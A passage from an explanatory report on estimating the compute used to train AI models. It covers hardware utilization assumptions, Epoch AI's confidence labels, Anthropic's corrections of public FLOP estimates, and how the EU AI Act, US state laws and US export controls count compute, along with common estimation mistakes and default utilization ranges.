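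2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 TFLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Little evidence supports such assumptions. In one Epoch AI analysis, only 22 models had utilization estimates, which showed a slight upward trend. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who developed the two methods, wrote in their summary that they were uncertain about the right utilization rate.

If nothing else is available, Epoch AI can infer compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. This works only if the new model's algorithms are about as efficient as those of the models on the curve. To estimate compute for leading models of 2024, the group therefore fitted the curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

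Epoch AI attaches one of three labels to each entry, and each label stands for a 90% confidence interval.

| Label | Error | Typical case | Range for an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | Only the utilization is assumed | 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 10 times either way | Number format also unknown | 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | Chips and time pieced together from indirect reports, as for GPT-4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

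Even a "confident" estimate can settle whether a model used more than 10²⁶ FLOP only if the estimate is below about 3.3 × 10²⁵ or above 3 × 10²⁶. Beam, at 40%, would have fallen just outside the "confident" range.

### Anthropic's correction of public estimates

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan 2026). Anthropic had made a similar correction before, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025).

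*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's Kaplan blames rapid algorithmic progress, which has made total training compute a poor guide to capability, rather than a wrong assumption about utilization. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Such progress would bias any compute estimate based on benchmark scores, because a model with better algorithms reaches the same score with less compute.

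One outsider's revised estimate depends on utilization indirectly, through the size of the model. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir_Nesov reconsidered a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models. Nesov had judged the models' size partly from Anthropic's profit margins on inference, assuming that its chips reached 60% to 70% of their limits while serving users. If the rate were lower, perhaps 40%, each chip would produce fewer tokens, so a smaller model would explain the same margins.

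The change in model size has a large effect because Nesov also assumes that tokens grow in proportion to parameters. The old guess was 650 billion active parameters with 120 tokens for each, and the new one is 450 billion with 60 tokens each:

- 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion tokens = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion tokens = 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The smaller model and the fewer tokens per parameter each account for about a factor of two in the fourfold drop. Nesov also now thinks Anthropic trained in BF16 instead of FP8. Nobody outside the company can check the new figures, and Nesov notes that they describe only "most" models, so the largest ones may have exceeded 10²⁶.

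### What the legal thresholds count

Some rules apply to the operations a developer performed to train a model, and others to a chip's peak performance. MFU matters only for the first kind.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | FLOP performed to train one model | 10²⁵ |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | FLOP performed to train one model | 10²⁶ |
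| US chip export controls (total processing performance) | One chip's dense peak, times the bits per number | 4,800 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes in its updated timeline that the EU amended the Act in 2026, so a provider near the threshold should read the consolidated text. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP.

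The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either method of estimation and allow an error of 30%. Their hardware formula is chips × time × peak × utilization. The forecast above ranges from 3.7 × 10²⁵ to 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 40% either side of its midpoint, so a developer would need its own measured MFU to comply. The guidelines define utilization only as an average percentage. Monitoring tools display a "GPU utilization" that is often near 100%, and a provider who used it would have put Llama 3.1 405B at 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost three times the actual figure.

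A provider must count more than pretraining compute. The total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data that the provider did not publish, even for samples it discarded. If it generated 100 answers and trained on the best ten, all 100 count. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, reward models and the training of a larger model whose outputs it distilled. It can also leave out the recomputation of activations, which added 29% to the FLOP in O'Brien and colleagues' runs.

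Every operation counts equally toward legal compute, whatever its precision, so moving a training run from BF16 to FP4 leaves the total unchanged, even though the run finishes sooner.

The US export measure, by contrast, weights operations by their precision. The Commerce Department's October 2023 text defines total processing performance as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second, times the number of bits. Since a multiply-accumulate is two FLOP, this equals the dense peak in TFLOP/s times the bits per number. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. The H100 scores about 15,800 in either BF16 or FP8.

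A chip's highest score in any format is used, so the B300 is rated at 54,000, its FP4 score, rather than 36,000, its BF16 score. A separate test covers chips with lower scores but high performance for their area. The department has revised its chip rules several times, so an exporter needs the version in force.

The US also has an older measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, for ordinary processors. AMD (2026) publishes a table of these values for its EPYC server chips.

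### Mistakes that change the answer

Using the sparse peak doubles the result for most chips. In the 90-day forecast, 50% of a sparse peak of 4,500 TFLOP/s gives 1.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which wrongly puts the run over 10²⁶.

**Mixing number formats** can cause larger errors. Hu's model trained at 1,600 TFLOP/s per GPU with NVIDIA's FP4 software. Multiplying the 44% MFU from the BF16 run by the FP4 peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s would give 4,400 TFLOP/s, nearly three times the actual rate. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak of the smallest format whenever a chip does several kinds of work. They accept that this overstates the total. That may suit a regulator who wants to miss nothing, but it is a poor rule for a best estimate.

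Applying one MFU to all hardware ignores differences in clock speed and software. Llama 3.1 averaged 35% MFU on the H100. That is 346 TFLOP/s, or 44% of the chip's best measured matmul rate. AMD's MI300X has a best measured rate of 668 TFLOP/s, so the same 44% gives 291 TFLOP/s, only 22% of its peak. Scaling by the best measured rate is safer than scaling by peak, though it does not correct for differences in the model or the network.

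Counting all of a company's chips as training overestimates the compute used for any one model. The 10,000 chips in the forecast, at 21% of peak for a full year, would do 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a developer would divide that among experiments, several models and users. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a disclosure in which 64% of a company's compute goes to research on capabilities, 19% goes to customers and 7% sits idle. Real figures are starting to appear, such as the snapshot in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

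Comparing countries or sites by peak performance alone can reverse their ranking. The MI300X's peak is 2.4 times the H100's in true FP32 arithmetic and 1.3 times in BF16, but its best measured matmul rate is 16% lower. This matters for national statistics because Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, report that Chinese statistical conventions start from theoretical FP32 peaks.

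Li and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a metering system, converted several chips into H100 equivalents twice, once from data sheets and once from their own calibration. The results differed by 74% for the MI300X and by 31% in the opposite direction for Huawei's Ascend 910B. Nobody can reproduce the calibrated values from data sheets, so the gap shows that the two methods disagree but is weaker evidence that either is right.

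Totals in "H100 equivalents" have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million of them. Such a total is useful for tracking growth, but which of two sites ranks higher may depend on the work they do. NVIDIA's H20, designed to comply with the US export rule, has a BF16 peak of 148 TFLOP/s, 15% of the H100's. Its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, higher than the H100's 3.35, so it could decode faster than an H100 while training much more slowly.

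### Default ranges

These ranges are reasonable starting points when a run's own figures are unavailable. They are judgments based on the measurements in the last column. Whole-run figures already include downtime.

| Use | Share of dense peak | Peak to use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best matrix multiplication, NVIDIA H100 to B300 | 73–80% | BF16 | Bekman's tests |
| Best matrix multiplication, AMD MI300X to MI355X | 50–62% | BF16 | Bekman's tests, recent software |
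| Dense model, pretraining, whole run | 30–45% | BF16 | Epoch AI; Llama 3.1 405B |
| Mixture-of-experts, pretraining on Blackwell, steady | 20–38% | BF16 | *Beam Model Technical Report*; Olmo-core tests |
| Mixture-of-experts, pretraining on Blackwell, whole run | 13–30% | BF16 | The same, less failures and restarts |
| Dense model, FP4 training, steady | 45–65% | BF16 | Hu, 32 GPUs |
| Reinforcement learning, whole stage | 1–15% | BF16 | No published default; between inference and training |
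| Inference, many users | 0.5–18% | Format served | GB300 and speech-model tests; memory-bandwidth limits |
| Inference, one user | Below 0.5% | Format served | Decode limit and speech-model tests |

The reinforcement learning range is the least reliable. If the developer discloses how many chips generated attempts and how many updated the weights, it is better to estimate the two groups separately, using the inference range for the generating chips and a training range for the others.
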